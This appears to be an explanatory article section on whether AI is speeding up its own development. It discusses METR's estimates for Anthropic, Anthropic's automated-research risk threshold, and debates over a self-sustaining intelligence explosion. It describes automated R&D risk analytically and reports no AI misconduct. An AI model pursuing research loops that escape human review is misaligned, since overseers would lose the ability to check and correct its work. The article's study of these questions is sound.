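Infobae reports that METR estimates AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration, though this number is also very uncertain. If the pace has gone from 1 to 1.9, AI would be responsible for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, or about 38 per cent of all of Anthropic's current progress. METR's lower and upper figures for the pace, 1.3 and 3, give 18 and 53 per cent. AI also helped somewhat before October 2025, so its full contribution is probably a little larger.

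AI's contribution is hard to separate from everything else that changed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Researchers sometimes find a new method that speeds up progress for a while. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that this happened when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. On three of its four measures, the reasoning models improved two or three times as fast as other models. The fourth showed no acceleration. Epoch AI adds that several other changes happened within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

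Most of AI's help inside Anthropic came from people using it as an assistant, and METR heard of only a few signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. So AI seems to have contributed substantially to its own improvement while still depending on people for much of the work. METR (2026) had already raised this possibility in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and objected that the company's argument overlooked how much research could speed up before AI had fully automated it.

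Anthropic set an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed this threshold by mid-July, but it also concludes, as Anthropic did, that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. The threshold is a policy choice, and it can be a sensible place to take precautions even if self-improvement does not sustain itself at that level.

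### From a faster pace to one that sustains itself

AI can double the speed of research while the multiplication factor, k, is still below one. Anthropic's supply of computing power was growing throughout the period METR studied, and people were still choosing the projects. A self-sustaining loop would have to keep going without either form of help.

Suppose that half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from more computing power and half from research. If computing power still contributes 0.5 times the earlier pace, research must now contribute 1.4 of the total 1.9, nearly three times as much as before. If Anthropic stopped adding chips, its pace would fall from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier pace. Nobody could tell from this number whether the pace would then rise or gradually fall as improvements got harder to find.

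As in the growth models, AI progress would keep accelerating only if better models sped up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Tom Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. According to Tadepalli, they focus on measuring how strongly each quantity responds to the others. His own model derives these responses from the way research divides into tasks, which requires more assumptions but makes better use of historical data. METR's later estimate suggests that AI speeds up research more than many people had thought, but it doesn't measure how quickly improvements are getting harder to find.

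Tadepalli also complains that every laboratory reports different statistics and that nobody knows which are the right ones, if any. When he sorts his simulations by how quickly AI becomes more efficient, none of the slowest fifth lead to a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85 per cent of the fastest fifth. METR had access to Anthropic's data on efficiency, so Anthropic may know much more about this than outsiders do.

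Before seeing the data, METR expected diminishing returns and the need for more computing power to make a marked acceleration unlikely. Afterwards, it found no evidence that a shortage of ideas, chips or training data would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident, because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it learned more. Progress for another 12 months would also fall far short of the many rounds of improvement that an intelligence explosion would need.

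The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, which suggests that its generation time is already short. But developers may have started one model before the previous one was ready, so a full round of the loop could take much longer than the gap between models.

Findings from outside the companies are similar. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys the published work and finds that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at producing later ones. It concludes that nobody has yet demonstrated self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

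### Choosing questions and judging results

People still supply most of the ideas for new AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models had come from. One was GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. The researchers who worked on its pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all of the central ideas, though AI had helped to carry them out.

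Their answers were less clear-cut for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the same day as its November report. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One credited it with important insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. People may misremember who thought of what, and they have some reason to credit themselves. But the difference between the two models suggests that AI had begun to help develop research ideas.

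Several researchers complained that the agents lacked "research taste" and produced low-quality work that someone had to check before building on it. In a separate poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. These answers are compatible, because a fast assistant can be more useful than a colleague to someone who already knows what to try.

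Kirgis and colleagues tested judgement more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The test is useful because the agents couldn't have read the answers and had no automatic score to aim for. However, it covered only two papers, and the original authors may have favoured their own approaches. Newer models have also come out since July.

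Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement about where Anthropic's models stood.

The skills that AI still lacks are therefore the hardest to test automatically, as the experiments on self-rewriting programs would suggest. Whether AI has reached human level at AI research currently depends on the task. AI is far better than an expert at speeding up a small training program, roughly as good as a junior colleague at tasks that take a few hours, and worse than an expert at judging whether the result is worth anything.

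Judging results may slow research more as AI gets better at everything else. Once people have no time to review more experiments, running them faster makes no difference. To speed up research further, agents would have to need less checking or do some of the checking themselves. Companies can also check less, but they then risk building on mistakes.

### How each side reads the evidence

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before most of the current evidence existed. Eleven worked or had worked at the leading AI companies, and nine were at universities. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first gets good at programming, then takes on parts of research, and finally makes discoveries by itself. They disagreed about what would happen after that.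 The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the companies.

People at the companies see internal models that outsiders don't, which might improve their judgement. They may also have joined because they already expected rapid progress, and many stand to gain from it. We can't tell from this sample which explanation is right. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, some of whom they found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, so those who agreed to take part were probably more interested in the subject than most researchers.

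Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies to increasingly keep models with advanced programming or research ability for their own use, and this expectation has held up well. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic depends partly on models kept for internal use.

Someone who believes in a sharp threshold can read the evidence from 2026 as a sign that AI is approaching it. Fermi's pile also responded more strongly each time the rod was pulled out further, before it became self-sustaining. On this view, nothing dramatic has happened yet because AI is weak at choosing questions, and progress will accelerate sharply once that weakness disappears. thezvi takes METR's findings to mean that full recursive self-improvement, which no longer needs people, may be less than a year away. He points out that METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher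 Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

If METR is right, those forecasters underestimated the speed-up. That doesn't mean there is a threshold ahead, and METR's estimate describes a gradual process in which people do better research with better tools. Before AI can improve itself without people, it must get better at a different kind of work from the kind it has improved at most. Todd's extrapolation assumes that AI will progress on the remaining work as it did on the first quarter.

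Sceptics take the same evidence as a sign that each gain depends on people. The writer Ramez Naam asked in September where the intelligence explosion was, and argued that AI's performance on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat. The success rates OpenAI published two months later rose considerably, although they may not cover the same tasks. Salvaggio worries instead that talk of an intelligence explosion helps to sell the AI boom. Commercial motives are a reason to want independent measurements, but they aren't evidence of what those measurements would show.

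The word "self" also causes confusion. Google co-founder Sergey Brin reportedly said in October that his company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. In the personal blog post *2027*, therandomarchivist takes this remark as a sign that AI will soon improve itself autonomously. But Brin was describing researchers and models working together on the next models, which is recursive self-improvement only in the broad sense of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

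There is little support here for the idea that self-improvement begins when AI matches people in general. AI was already contributing to AI research while it still failed at tasks that any competent researcher can do. Someone who believes in the threshold can accept this and still argue that k will pass one only when AI has expert judgement. A sceptic can reply that k might pass one earlier, with people supplying the judgement, or might never pass it.

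Both a sharp threshold and a gradual loop allow for faster progress in 2027, so faster progress alone wouldn't show which view is right. A better test would be to measure how the speed-up changes as agents take over the work people still do. If Anthropic's pace rose from 2 to 2.5 times its old rate when agents began to choose experiments well, judgement would look like one more task among many. A rise from 2 to 10 times would mean that the last human tasks had been holding everything else back.
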